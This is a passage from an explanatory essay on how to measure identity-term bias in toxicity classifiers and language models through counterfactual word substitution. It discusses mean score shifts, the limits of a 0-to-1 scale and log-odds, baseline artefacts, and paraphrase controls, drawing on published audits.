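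These two explanations mean very different things in practice. With a high threshold, a LabelDist above 0.9 could mean that only a few labels changed. With a very low threshold, most labels might have changed, but few sites would reject comments at such low scores. Knowing the threshold and the number of toxic labels before and after each replacement would settle which explanation is correct.

### Commercial services and newer models

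In the largest recent application of the method, Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial services between March and July 2024. They replaced 34 words for marginalised groups, rather than pronouns, with words for a dominant group, such as "gay" with "straight". They made 25,738 pairs of sentences from templates by Dixon and colleagues and 9,190 pairs from real posts in HateXplain.

"Gay" scored 0.24 higher than its counterpart on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". Hartmann and colleagues report these differences as negative numbers because they subtract in the opposite order. As with disability, the result depends heavily on which word the tester chooses for the group. Terms for LGBTQ+ people scored higher than their counterparts in every service. Amazon's service reacted most strongly to terms for Muslims and Jews, and OpenAI's appeared the least biased overall.

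The result also depends on the comparison word. Averaged over the five services, "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21 and "Being white is fun" scored 0.33. This could mean that "Asian" lowers the score, that "white" raises it, or both. Comparing each word with a neutral baseline, as in the original method, would separate these effects.

The audit could not update the findings on disability because the templates contained none of the disability terms and HateXplain provided only 31 suitable pairs, too few for a reliable estimate.

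Testers working in other languages also need new lists of terms. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* that translating an English list was not enough. They included "Moroccan", which names a prominent minority in the Netherlands, and left out "Sikh", which seldom appears in Dutch hate speech. Some of their substitutions were ungrammatical because Dutch adjectives change form to match the noun.

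Wang and Song report labels rather than scores for newer language models. In their September 2026 test, changing the group changed the label in 10.5% of the 325 hateful templates for Hy4 Preview, 6.2% for DeepSeek Flash, 2.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. None of the models missed hate against disabled people significantly more often than hate against the other groups. Because these percentages are shares of all the hateful templates, they avoid the instability of the Jaccard distance, but they don't measure changes in a model's judgement that are too small to change the label.

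## What averaging across sentences hides

A term can have a small mean shift and still change the toxicity scores of some sentences a great deal, as "deaf" did. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021), Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues objected to ScoreSens because it is a mean over all sentences. One of them, Prabhakaran, was also the first author of the paper that introduced the measure.

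Ghosh and colleagues looked for words that Perspective API scored wrongly in tweets from seven countries, including India, Nigeria and Mexico. Some were neutral words that raised the toxicity score, and others were local slurs that the model failed to detect. They argued that an inoffensive word should hardly change any score, while a highly offensive one should raise all scores. A word that does neither may point to an unfair association or a gap in what the model has learned. To find such words, they used templates with a wide range of baseline scores and examined how each word's effect on the score varied from mild sentences to hostile ones.

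Simple arithmetic shows that the mean discards this information. Showing that the discarded information reveals which effects are unfair is harder, because a scale bounded at 0 and 1 produces some of the same patterns by itself.

### Equal means, different labels

Suppose a tester inserts three terms into five sentences with baseline scores from 0.1 to 0.9. The table gives invented score shifts, with the new scores in brackets.

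| Baseline score | Term A | Term B | Term C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 (0.20) | 0.40 (0.50) | 0 (0.10) |
| 0.3 | 0.25 (0.55) | 0.30 (0.60) | 0.15 (0.45) |
| 0.5 | 0.25 (0.75) | 0 (0.50) | 0.25 (0.75) |
| 0.7 | 0.10 (0.80) | 0 (0.70) | 0.20 (0.90) |
| 0.9 | 0 (0.90) | 0 (0.90) | 0.10 (1.00) |
| Mean shift | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

All three terms have a mean shift of 0.14, although no sentence shifts by that amount. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier already labels the bottom three sentences toxic. Term A pushes one more sentence over the threshold, term B pushes two, and term C changes no labels. At a threshold of 0.75, A and C add two toxic labels each, and B adds none.

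Terms B and C also call for different judgements. B raises the scores of mild sentences, where a neutral group name should make no difference. C mostly raises the scores of sentences that are already hostile, where a higher score can be reasonable. "I hate Muslims" attacks a religious group, whereas "I hate people" is a general complaint, so the pair is arguably an asymmetric counterfactual. This supports Ghosh and colleagues' view that knowing which sentences a term affects helps a tester decide whether the effect is wanted.

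In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) rewrote comments to remove references to a religion or another group, then measured the average change in Perspective API's score. They noted that if a site removes comments above a threshold, users will notice only the shifts near that threshold. They still recommended examining all the shifts, because those further away can reveal a bias before it affects anyone. For example, Term B causes no visible harm at a threshold of 0.75, but it would if the site lowered the threshold to 0.5.

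Averages have the same weakness in other fields. *Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) presents eight graphs of imaginary treatments, all with an average effect of 0.1. In one graph everybody benefits equally, in another a few people benefit greatly and the rest not at all, and in a third only people in an intermediate zone benefit. The paper also describes a doctor who expected a drug to raise survival by 25 percentage points. In the simplest case, the drug would save 250 of every 1,000 patients and make no difference to the other 750, so no patient would receive a benefit of 25 points.

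### Shifts that cancel out

The mean shift can be zero even when a term changes almost every score. Suppose term D shifts the same five sentences by 0.20, 0.25, 0, −0.25 and −0.20. Its ScoreSens is 0, the same as for a term with no effect. The new scores are 0.30, 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.70. At a threshold of 0.5, the site would now remove a mild comment (0.55) and leave up a hostile one (0.45).

Averaging the absolute values of the shifts avoids this problem and gives 0.18 for term D. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) used a similar measure to test language models that grade customer-service calls. They changed details such as the agent's name in 3,000 transcripts and calculated the mean absolute difference between the scores. They also found that yes-or-no judgements flipped between 5.4%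 and 13.0% of the time across 18 models.

Positive and negative shifts can't cancel out in either of these figures, but the figures don't show direction, so they don't reveal whether agents with women's names received lower grades. A mean absolute shift also fails to separate terms A, B and C, because none of their shifts is negative and the result is still 0.14 for each.

### How the mix of sentences changes the mean

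The five sentences in the table count equally in the average, as if a fifth of all comments scored 0.1, another fifth 0.3, and so on. Real collections are rarely so even. The next table applies the same shifts to two other mixes. In both, 10% of sentences have a baseline score of 0.3, 10% have 0.5 and 10% have 0.7. The remaining 70% have a baseline score of 0.1 in the mild mix and 0.9 in the hostile mix.

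| Term | Mean shift, even mix | Mean shift, mild mix | Mean shift, hostile mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| D | 0 | 0.14 | −0.14 |

The classifier is the same, but B now has the largest mean in the mild mix and C has the largest in the hostile mix. Term D appears to raise scores in one mix and lower them in the other.

The mean shift depends on the mix of sentences even for an outright slur. If a slur raises every sentence's score to 0.95, whatever the baseline, its mean shift is 0.73 in the mild mix and 0.17 in the hostile one. A tester who measured the slur on hostile comments and term B on mild ones would get a larger mean shift for B (0.31), although the slur gives a higher score than B in every sentence.

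This makes published mean shifts hard to compare. Fryer and colleagues used only comments that at most 10% of annotators had marked as toxic, because they were looking for harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags. A term like C would look almost harmless in such a sample. Other researchers use test sets in which half the sentences are hateful. Ordinary comments are much milder, so a mean over a random sample mainly reflects a term's effect on mild sentences.

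Gelman and colleagues recommend poststratification, a standard statistical correction in which a researcher estimates the effect separately for each kind of case, then weights the estimates by how common each kind is in the new population. A site could do this with the first table by weighting each shift by the share of its own comments at that baseline. It could not do so if the tester had published only the mean of 0.14.

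### What a scale from 0 to 1 does to the shifts

If a sentence has a baseline score of 0.9, a new word can raise that score by at most 0.1, however offensive the word is. Score shifts can therefore differ between sentences even if the model treats the word the same way in all of them.

Many classifiers first combine the evidence in a text into a number with no upper or lower limit. They then convert that number into a score between 0 and 1, usually with the logistic function. For a score p, the number before conversion is the log-odds:

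log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Adding a constant d to the log-odds multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by e^d. For d = 1.5, the multiplier is about 4.48. A sentence that scores 0.1 has odds of 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 4.48 gives 0.498, so the new score is 0.498 / 1.498, or 0.33. The same calculation for all five baselines gives:

| Baseline score | Score after adding 1.5 to the log-odds | Shift |
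|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

Adding the same amount d to a sentence's log-odds of toxicity changes its score by an amount that depends on the baseline score p. When d is small, the change is approximately d × p × (1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. For larger positive d, the change peaks at a lower baseline because scores cannot exceed 1. For d = 1.5, the peak is at about p = 0.32.

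Ghosh and colleagues found a hump of this kind for words such as "muslim" and "feminist", which changed the scores of mid-range templates most, and took it as a sign of undesirable bias. Any consistent increase for "muslim" is undesirable, but the hump adds little evidence of bias, because a mild insult that rightly added 1.5 to the log-odds would produce the same shape. They also found that strong insults raised every template to a very high score. Adding a constant 5 to the log-odds could do that too, since it would lift all five sentences in the table to at least 0.94. The two groups of words may therefore differ only in how much they add to the log-odds. If so, a single log-odds number per word would lose no information.

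Psychologists have met the same problem. People tend to judge a statement as truer when they have seen it before, and the increase is largest for statements they are unsure about. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, fitted four explanations to data from two experiments. A constant effect on an unbounded scale was the best explanation for both, with a probability of at least 0.98 if all four were equally likely beforehand. They also simulated an earlier test that used only the position of the peak. With 80 statements and a small effect that really was strongest in the middle, the test ruled out a constant effect in only 12% of simulations. A classifier's scores are less noisy than people's judgements, but a handful of sentences is still unlikely to distinguish a constant effect from one that is strongest in the middle.

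The scale cannot explain every difference between sentences, however. The word "deaf" raised Perspective API's score for "I am a person" from 0.08 to 0.44, an increase of 2.2 in log-odds. The same increase would raise a score of 0.02 to 0.16, or 0.5 to 0.90. With the same effect on Reddit comments, recommended hearing phrases could produce an average shift as low as the observed 0.03 only if nearly all the comments scored extremely close to 0 or 1. The tests differ, since the Reddit phrases replaced a pronoun, but the scale is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

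### Choosing between scores and log-odds

Log-odds are better for studying what a model has learned about a word, because a word that always adds the same amount will produce the same shift in every sentence. The statistics paper *New relevance and significance measures to replace p-values* makes a broader case for log-odds. A change from 0.50 to 0.55 is about the same size in log-odds as one from 0.10 to 0.12, and the paper treats changes of equal size on this scale as about equally important.

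Measuring changes in log-odds is sensible for the risk of a disease, but less so for moderation. A change from 0.01 to 0.02 is about as large in log-odds as one from 0.50 to 0.67, yet few sites would treat a comment that scores 0.02 differently from one that scores 0.01. A tester who wants to learn what happens to people's comments should keep the original scores and the site's threshold.

Log-odds are also infinite at the ends of the scale, and term C raises one sentence's score to 1.00. If the service reported that score as 0.99, C's mean shift would be 1.1 in log-odds, and if it reported 0.999, the mean would be 1.6. The result would depend mainly on how the service rounds its scores. Using log-odds doesn't solve the problem of averaging either, since the means for A and B are still almost equal, at 0.70 and 0.69.

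The pattern depends partly on the choice of conversion. Aktepe and Heck used the probit, which is based on the normal distribution. An effect that is constant in probits is larger at the ends of the scale than in the middle when converted to log-odds.

Whether two lines on a graph cross does not depend on the choice of scale, as long as the scale preserves the order of scores. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, a paper on measurement in psychology, explains that such a rescaling can remove differences between two lines only if they do not cross. The lines for terms A and B cross. B gives the higher score in the sentence with a baseline of 0.1 (0.50 against 0.20), but A gives the higher score in the sentence with a baseline of 0.5 (0.75 against 0.50), so no rescaling can make one term simply a stronger version of the other. The line for term D crosses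 the baseline itself, so no rescaling can make its effect constant.

### Plotting a shift against its own baseline

Plotting a term's shifts against the baseline scores to see where the term acts can create a pattern where none exists, because the baseline score affects both axes. It is each point's horizontal position, and the tester subtracts it to calculate the shift.

*How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level* (Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini, 2022) demonstrates the problem with two unrelated lists of 50 random numbers, which stood for people's performance before and after imaginary brain stimulation. The correlation between the first list and the change was −0.67, close to the expected value of −0.71, so people who started low seemed to improve and people who started high seemed to get worse. Doctors have made the same mistake with real patients. According to *Assessing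 the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, many trials of blood pressure drugs seemed to show that the drugs worked better in people with very high pressure, but this pattern disappeared under more suitable analysis.

Quirks of wording can affect classifier scores much as random noise would, even though the scores are not random. In one sentence, the model may give "he" an unusually high score for no good reason, and any replacement removes that excess. Sentences with high baselines are more likely to contain such an excess, so their scores tend to fall when the word changes, while the scores of sentences with low baselines tend to rise.

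A formula that Lega and colleagues discuss gives the size of the distortion. If quirks of this kind make up 10% of the variance in baseline scores, and a term's true effect is the same in every sentence, the fitted line will have a slope of −0.10. The shift will then appear to be 0.08 lower at a baseline of 0.9 than at 0.1, a difference more than twice as large as most of the mean shifts for names in the 2019 study. Term D has the same general pattern, but with a slope of −0.65. Quirks alone could produce that slope only if they made up 65% of the variance.

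Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Use the average of the two scores.** The statistician Oldham suggested plotting the change against the mean of the scores before and after. Aktepe and Heck object that this mean already includes part of the effect, though the choice hardly mattered in their data, where the two versions had a correlation of 0.993.
- **Compare the variances.** Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, divide the variance of the later scores by that of the earlier ones. A ratio different from 1 suggests a real link between baseline and change. It is 0.28 for term B, which raises only the low scores, and 1.34 for term C.

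Goldsmith and colleagues acknowledge that neither remedy deals with the limits of the scale. Adding 1.5 to the log-odds of all five sentences gives a variance ratio of 0.66, even though the shift is the same for each sentence.

Testers of classifiers have a simpler option, because they can score a sentence as often as they like. They can score each sentence twice, with a different neutral word each time, such as "someone" and "a person", then use one score to order the sentences and the other to calculate the shift. A quirk in how the model handles either word will then affect only one axis.

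### Evidence from the 2019 study

In the 2019 study, names tended to change the scores of mild sentences more than those of hostile ones. The absolute shift, averaged over all the names, had a correlation of −0.48 with the baseline score. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggested that names matter more when a sentence has few other signs of toxicity. A linear relationship with the baseline score explains just under a quarter of the variance in these shifts (0.48² = 0.23), so other features of the sentences must also matter.

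The limits of the scale probably did not cause this correlation. Most names had small effects, and a small constant effect in log-odds shifts scores most near 0.5. Ordinary comments mostly score below 0.5, so their shifts should have grown with the baseline score, producing a positive correlation. Prabhakaran and colleagues do not report the distribution of their baseline scores, so this argument assumes that the comments were fairly typical. Both correlated quantities also depend on the baseline score, and taking absolute values makes the resulting distortion hard to predict.

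The Reddit ScoreRange is stronger evidence, although Prabhakaran and colleagues did not use it this way. It was 0.107, about twice the 0.05 gap between the highest and lowest name averages, because the highest- and lowest-scoring names changed from comment to comment. The limits of the scale cannot explain this reordering. If each name added a fixed amount to the log-odds, the shifts in score would vary with the comment's baseline, but the names would stay in the same order in every comment, and the ScoreRange would equal the gap between the averages.

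The figures can also be used to roughly estimate how much the averages leave out. If the two spreads have a similar shape, the ratio of their variances is the square of the ratio of their ranges, (0.05 / 0.107)², or about 0.22. Consistent differences between names would then account for roughly a fifth of the variance in scores within a comment, and the rest would come from how particular names combine with particular wordings.

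Some of that remainder may have nothing to do with the people named, because any edit can change a model's output. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them, compared with 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. Names differ in length, spelling and rarity as well as in reputation, so similar instability could explain part of the ScoreRange. A tester could check by inserting the same number of invented names. If their ScoreRange were also close to 0.1, the reputations of the people on the original list would explain little of the variation within comments.

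The cause of a score change matters to a tester who wants to show that a model is biased against a particular person or group, though not to someone whose comment is removed. Averaging helps the tester because quirks that raise the score in some sentences and lower it in others largely cancel over 1,000 comments, leaving the consistent part of the effect.

### When the mean is enough

A perturbation can shift a model's scores consistently and still change very few labels. Yang and colleagues tested whether the language model Qwen3-32B associates men with professorships by swapping the gender in 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of the answer "professor" by about 0.5 on average. But swapping the gender flipped the label only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, because most biographies were far from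 the boundary between the two answers. Someone who counted only the labels might have concluded that the model was essentially unbiased. Yang and colleagues attribute this loss of information to converting scores into labels, not to averaging as such.

The mean effect of a perturbation should also be compared with a baseline. In 70 scenarios about high-stakes decisions, changing a person's race, gender or age shifted the log-odds of two Llama models by up to 1.0, but none of the 14 shifts tested was significantly larger than the shift from a paraphrase that changed a similar number of words.

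The overall mean is also more precise than estimates for separate parts of the scale. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error grows from 0.003 for all 1,000 comments to 0.014 for a group of 50, such as those with baselines above 0.7. Gelman and colleagues, who generally argue for studying variation, say that estimating how an effect differs between groups can take 16 times as many cases as estimating the effect itself. This is a serious obstacle in medicine but a smaller one here, because scoring a thousand more sentences costs far less than recruiting a thousand more patients.

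A tester with a long list of terms has to decide which to examine first. Ghosh and colleagues had 666 candidate words for India alone, too many to inspect one graph at a time. Sorting the words by mean shift would quickly find those with a strong, consistent effect. Also sorting them by mean absolute shift would catch terms like D, whose effects cancel out in the mean.

The ranking of two terms is reliable when one scores at least as high as the other in every sentence. Its mean shift will then be at least as large in any mix of those sentences, and it will produce at least as many toxic labels at any threshold. A slur that raises every sentence's score to 0.95 outranks both A and B in this way. The ranking of A and B depends on the mix, because each scores higher than the other in some sentences.

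If a term shifts the score by the same amount in every sentence, the mean describes the shifts completely. If the shifts vary but the test sentences are a random sample of the site's own comments, ScoreSens, the mean shift, gives the average change in score that the term would cause on that site, without reweighting. It does not give the number of comments the site would wrongly remove. To find that, the site can use the same scores to count the harmless comments that cross its threshold when the term is inserted.

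## What natural sentences bring into the measurement

Prabhakaran and colleagues took their test sentences from real online comments. Ghosh and colleagues objected that naturally occurring sentences would "introduce numerous unknown correlational effects", and wrote 33 templates instead. They gave no example of such an effect and did not compare natural sentences with templates, so judging the objection means working out what the effects might be.

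The word "correlational" comes from a distinction Ghosh and colleagues draw earlier in the paper. When a word is common in tweets that a classifier scores as toxic, they call the association causal if the classifier raises the score whenever the word appears, and correlational if people tend to use the word alongside insults that raise the score.

Substitution is a good way to tell a classifier's reaction to a word from its reaction to the words that usually surround it. Suppose people mostly write about landlords when they are angry. A list of words found in toxic comments would then include "landlord", whether or not the classifier reacts to it. But if a tester replaces "he" with "the landlord" in 1,000 comments about other people, the angry words that usually surround "landlord" no longer affect the result. Real comments are no worse than templates for this purpose.

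This works only if the tester puts every term into the same sentences. Prabhakaran and colleagues did so, because they chose comments that contained a pronoun. Hartmann and colleagues, in the part of their audit that used real posts, started from posts that already contained a group's name and replaced that name. Each group therefore has its own set of sentences, and the objection is right about that design. Suppose a classifier adds 0.20 to the score for any group name in a short comment and 0.05 in a long one. If 80% of the comments about one group are short and only 20% of those about another, the mean shifts will be 0.17 and 0.08, even though the classifier treats the two names identically.

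### What the swap leaves uncontrolled

Even when every term goes into the same sentences, several things can distort the result. Some bias the mean shift in a consistent direction, and testing more sentences of the same kind will not correct this. Others only add spread, which makes the mean less precise, but this error shrinks as the number of sentences grows. The example sentences below are invented.

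| Problem | Before the swap | After the swap | Effect on the mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative mix of contexts | "He missed another penalty." (from a set made up mostly of football comments) | "A Muslim missed another penalty." | Bias, for any site with other kinds of comment |
| Effect that depends on the wording | "She brought soup." "She got off with a warning again." | "A Muslim brought soup." "A Muslim got off with a warning again." | Spread, if the sentences are a fair sample |
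| Clues to the original person or group | "Every Muslim at our mosque brought food." | "Every Christian at our mosque brought food." | Bias if the tester searched for the group's name, otherwise mostly spread |
| Ungrammatical or senseless result | "He forgot his own birthday." | "Deaf people forgot his own birthday." | Bias if the classifier reacts to broken sentences |
| Term with several meanings | "Keep straight on past the bank." | "Keep gay on past the bank." | Bias |

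The mix of contexts in templates can also be unrepresentative, since whoever writes them chooses it. The problem seems to have been modest in the 2019 study, where the toxicity ScoreRange was similar for all four sources of comments, though the highest-scoring names could still have differed between sources.

A classifier may react to "Muslim" in a sentence about a police warning but not in one about soup. This dependence on wording is part of how the classifier behaves, not an error, and the mean effect over a random sample of a site's comments is still the right mean for that site.

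Leftover clues to the group are more troublesome. Perspective API scored one of Ghosh and colleagues' examples, "ya ALLAH have mercy on those muslims suffering out there", at 0.67, and at 0.36 with "people" in place of "muslims". The second score is still high for a prayer, perhaps partly because of the word "ALLAH". If so, the difference of 0.31 understates how much mentions of Islam raise the score, because both versions contain one.

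Some posts make it easy to guess the group they mention. In *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) removed the group's name from 500 posts on Gab, a social network, and asked three annotators to choose the original from four options. The annotators were right 75% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. But the researchers had picked posts for which a language model rated the original group as the most likely of 77, and only 2.9% of posts met that condition. The annotators were also members of the research team and had experience of labelling hate speech.

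Such clues can bias the mean, depending on how the tester found the sentences. If the tester searched for "Muslim", many of the sentences will contain other references to Islam, so replacing only that word will tend to understate the effect. If the tester searched for "he", the clues will point to different kinds of people. They may clash with an inserted term in one comment and fit it in the next, so they mostly add spread.

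Ungrammatical sentences can bias a comparison between terms, because some terms fit into sentences more easily than others. Suppose ungrammatical sentences score 0.05 higher, and one term makes 30% of the sentences ungrammatical while another makes 10% ungrammatical. Grammar alone will then make the first term's mean shift 0.01 higher than the second's, which is more than the 0.007 shift that Hutchinson and colleagues found for recommended disability phrases. Fryer and colleagues suspect that classifiers built on large language models will be more sensitive to fluency and word order than older ones. If so, this problem will grow.

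Words with several meanings cause trouble mainly when the tester searches for a group's name and swaps it out, since a search for "straight", "black" or "white" will also find sentences about straight roads, black coffee and white paint. If a fifth of the sentences use the word in another sense and the swap doesn't change the classifier's score on them, the mean shift will be a fifth too small.

### Changing more than one word

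Researchers have tried to avoid leftover clues and broken grammar by changing every word that depends on the one they replace. *BiasFinder* (2021), a tool for testing sentiment classifiers, first finds which words in a text refer to the same person and infers that person's gender from them. It then turns each mention of the person's name into a slot, so that the new name appears throughout and agrees with the pronouns.

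*Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) extends this to words associated with a group. In a sentence about a statue of Christ in a church, replacing only "Christ" or only "church" gives Vishnu in a church or Christ in a temple. Lohia therefore changes words singly and in combination, so that "She is going to church" also becomes "He is going to temple". A grammar checker and language models are then used to discard unrealistic results.

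Fryer and colleagues had a language model rewrite whole comments. The model changed "headscarves" to "yarmulkes" and "Muslim woman" to "Jewish man" when told to make one comment "not about Muslims". It attempted each rewrite up to 16 times. Automatic filters removed poor attempts, and human raters then checked that a rewrite was fluent, no longer mentioned the group, deserved the same toxicity label and kept roughly the same meaning.

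The rewritten comments read better and avoid the clues that a one-word swap leaves behind, but their scores are harder to interpret because rewriting also changes things the tester did not mean to test. In another of these comments, a question about whether the Muslim Brotherhood, Saudi Arabia or Qatar was influencing somebody became a question about Democrats, Republicans and the Supreme Court. If the two versions score differently, the cause could be the religion, the countries or the switch to American politics.

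### Comments that should change score

Real comments also contain asymmetric counterfactuals, like the comparison of Hitler with Gandhi. Garg and colleagues looked at how much such cases matter for identity terms. They measured a classifier's reaction to swaps by the counterfactual token fairness gap:

gap(x) = mean over x′ in Φ(x) of |f(x) − f(x′)|

Here x is a comment that contains an identity term, and Φ(x) is the set of versions of it with other identity terms. A dataset's gap is the average gap of its comments. Unlike ScoreSens, the gap does not depend on the direction of the change, and it compares identity terms with one another instead of with a neutral word.

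Garg and colleagues expected asymmetric counterfactuals to be rarer among non-toxic comments. Most swaps will leave a harmless comment harmless, but if a comment is toxic only because it repeats a stereotype about one group, most swaps will make it harmless, so its score should change. They therefore reported results for toxic and non-toxic comments separately. They used comments of at most ten words or punctuation marks from a private collection, because swaps are more likely to make sense in short texts. They also used templates in which another word, such as an adjective, determines whether the sentence is toxic, so no swap should change the score.

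| Sentences | Gap for 35 main terms | Gap for terms held back |
|---|---|---|
| Real comments, non-toxic | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Real comments, toxic | 0.241 | 0.071 |
| Templates, non-toxic | 0.180 | – |
| Templates, toxic | 0.061 | – |

The main terms fit the prediction. In templates, where every swap should be harmless, the gap was much smaller for toxic sentences than for non-toxic ones, but in real comments it was larger for toxic ones. Legitimate differences in meaning could explain this, as could blunter insults in the templates, which would reduce the identity term's effect on the score. For the held-out terms, however, the gap in real comments was smaller for toxic comments than for non-toxic ones, so the larger gap for toxic comments is not a general rule.

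Garg and colleagues got more direct evidence by removing the classifier's sensitivity to identity terms and checking what it missed. During training, they penalized any difference in log-odds between a comment and the same comment with a different identity term. With a strong penalty, the gap for the main terms fell to 0.002 on non-toxic comments and 0.004 on toxic ones. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both scored 0.14. The classifier's overall accuracy hardly changed, but it caught fewer of the toxic comments that contain identity terms.

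In the test set, the repaired classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught. One of the researchers read them and judged that 27 had an asymmetric counterfactual. The repaired classifier also caught 20 comments that the original had missed, and none of these had an asymmetric counterfactual.

So about a third of the newly missed comments (27 of 83) were cases in which the identity term should have counted. Garg and colleagues fairly call this a large part of the loss, but the other 56 comments were toxic for reasons unrelated to which group they named. The proportion of asymmetric comments is probably lower among toxic comments in general, because the comments that a classifier misses once it ignores identity terms are the ones whose scores depended most on those terms.

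A tester can reduce the problem by using only non-toxic comments, but this requires labels, which the method otherwise doesn't need. It also doesn't solve the problem completely. Garg and colleagues point out that a harmless mention of "black power" becomes a racist slogan if "white" replaces "black". They also found that applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments did little to protect the differences that should remain. The gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the classifier had learned to treat the terms as near-synonyms everywhere.

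Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tried to filter out asymmetric cases automatically. They used the language model GPT-2 to calculate how likely each sentence was, by adding up the log-probability of each word given the words before it:

log P(x) = Σ log P(x_i | x_0, …, x_{i−1})

They kept a swap only if the new sentence was at least as likely as the original. For example, the filter discards a swap that puts "Buddhists" into a stereotype about Muslims, because the stereotype becomes less likely. Many of the discarded swaps had evidently misled the classifier. When they trained it to score all swapped versions of non-hateful posts alike, its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections on a scale to 100, fell from 73.3 to 70.0 on Gab posts. With only the swaps that passed the filter, it stayed at 73.3. On posts from a white supremacist forum, the filter raised the score from 78.5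 to 82.0.

The filter is less suitable for testing. A sentence becomes less likely whenever the new word is rare, so the filter would discard most swaps that introduce a seldom-mentioned group. It also relies on GPT-2's stereotypes, which may be the associations a tester is looking for in the classifier. When annotators had to pick the better of two swaps, they agreed with the filter only 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

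### Any edit can move a score

Even when a swap makes sense and the term should not matter, the edit can change more than the tester intends. Replacing "he" with "a deaf person" introduces a disability, but it also makes the sentence longer and replaces a very common word with rarer ones. Yang and colleagues call such an edit a compound treatment, a term from medical statistics, because it combines the change the tester wants with the particular words that produce it. They argue that testers should compare each swap with a harmless edit of the same size, since the score alone cannot be used to separate the two effects.

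On the medical questions described in the previous section, the smaller of two DeepSeek-R1 models changed about one answer in seven after a gender swap and about the same share after a paraphrase, so there was no clear evidence that gender mattered. The larger model changed 7.4% of its answers after gender swaps and 6.0% after paraphrases, a statistically significant difference. Subtracting the paraphrase rate therefore reduced the larger model's estimated gender effect from 7.4 percentage points to 1.4 but did not remove it.

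Yang and colleagues also repeated a 2025 study by Gourabathina and colleagues, which had concluded that a patient's gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence doctors. The test used 100 descriptions of patients and three yes-or-no questions about treatment. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added hesitant phrases such as "I think", or added dramatic language. They compared each kind of edit with a paraphrase, using two Llama models and five measures of change, which gave 120 comparisons. After correction for the number of tests, only five were significant, all for dramatic language on the smaller model. None of the gender edits had a detectable effect.

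A third example comes from pain treatment. In a test of the old model GPT-2 Large, 5 of 28 comparisons between patients of different race and gender were significant. For four of those five, a paraphrase also had a significant effect.

The control has to change about as much text as the edit being tested. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of a patient's description, the smaller Llama model changed its answer to one of the questions 6% of the time, compared with 14% when they paraphrased 60%. They also tried a simpler control, adding one irrelevant sentence about a relative coming to the appointment. Compared with this control, hesitant and dramatic language seemed to have large effects on both models, but much of the apparent effect probably came from the amount of text changed, since those edits typically rewrote more than half of the description.

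Four of the five significant results came from per-sample measures, which compare a model's probabilities for each answer before and after an edit, one text at a time. Aggregate measures such as the flip rate use only the final answers. In simulations, per-sample measures reliably found moderate effects that aggregate measures missed almost entirely. Likewise, in a set of 1,724 real biographies, swapping the gender had a clear effect on Qwen3-8B's probabilities (p ≈ 0.00002) but no significant effect on its answers (p = 0.09). ScoreSens has the same advantage over LabelDist.

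The test might find so little because it is too strict. To rule this out, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and then asked whether the patient was male. The two Llama models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time, far more often than after a paraphrase. The test can therefore detect strong effects, but it may miss weak ones, since 100 descriptions is a small sample and a paraphrase may itself alter the meaning slightly, which makes a real effect harder to distinguish.

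The argument also has a gap where direction matters. In the high-stakes decisions described earlier, no change of race, gender or age had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase, but the measures Yang and colleagues used there ignore whether a change is up or down. An edit that consistently favours one group could therefore look the same as a paraphrase whose effects cancel out on average. ScoreSens is less exposed to random sensitivity than a flip rate because it keeps the sign of each shift. It still needs a control for anything that shifts all the scores in the same direction, such as replacing a short pronoun with a long phrase.

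### Adding a control to a toxicity test

A toxicity test is easier to control than a medical one because the edit is small and always in the same place. A tester might want to know how the phrase "a deaf person" affects a classifier's score.

1. Choose about ten neutral phrases with the same grammar and length, such as "a retired person", "a married person" and "a left-handed person". One is not enough, since each has quirks of its own. Perspective API scored "I am a tall person" lower than "I am a person".
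2. Put the test phrase and every control phrase into the same sentences and score them all.
3. For each sentence, subtract the average shift for the control phrases from the shift for the test phrase.
4. Average these differences over all the sentences and calculate the standard error from them.

If C is the set of control phrases, the result for one sentence is:

controlled shift = [f(x_n) − f(x)] − mean over c in C of [f(x_c) − f(x)] = f(x_n) − mean over c in C of f(x_c)

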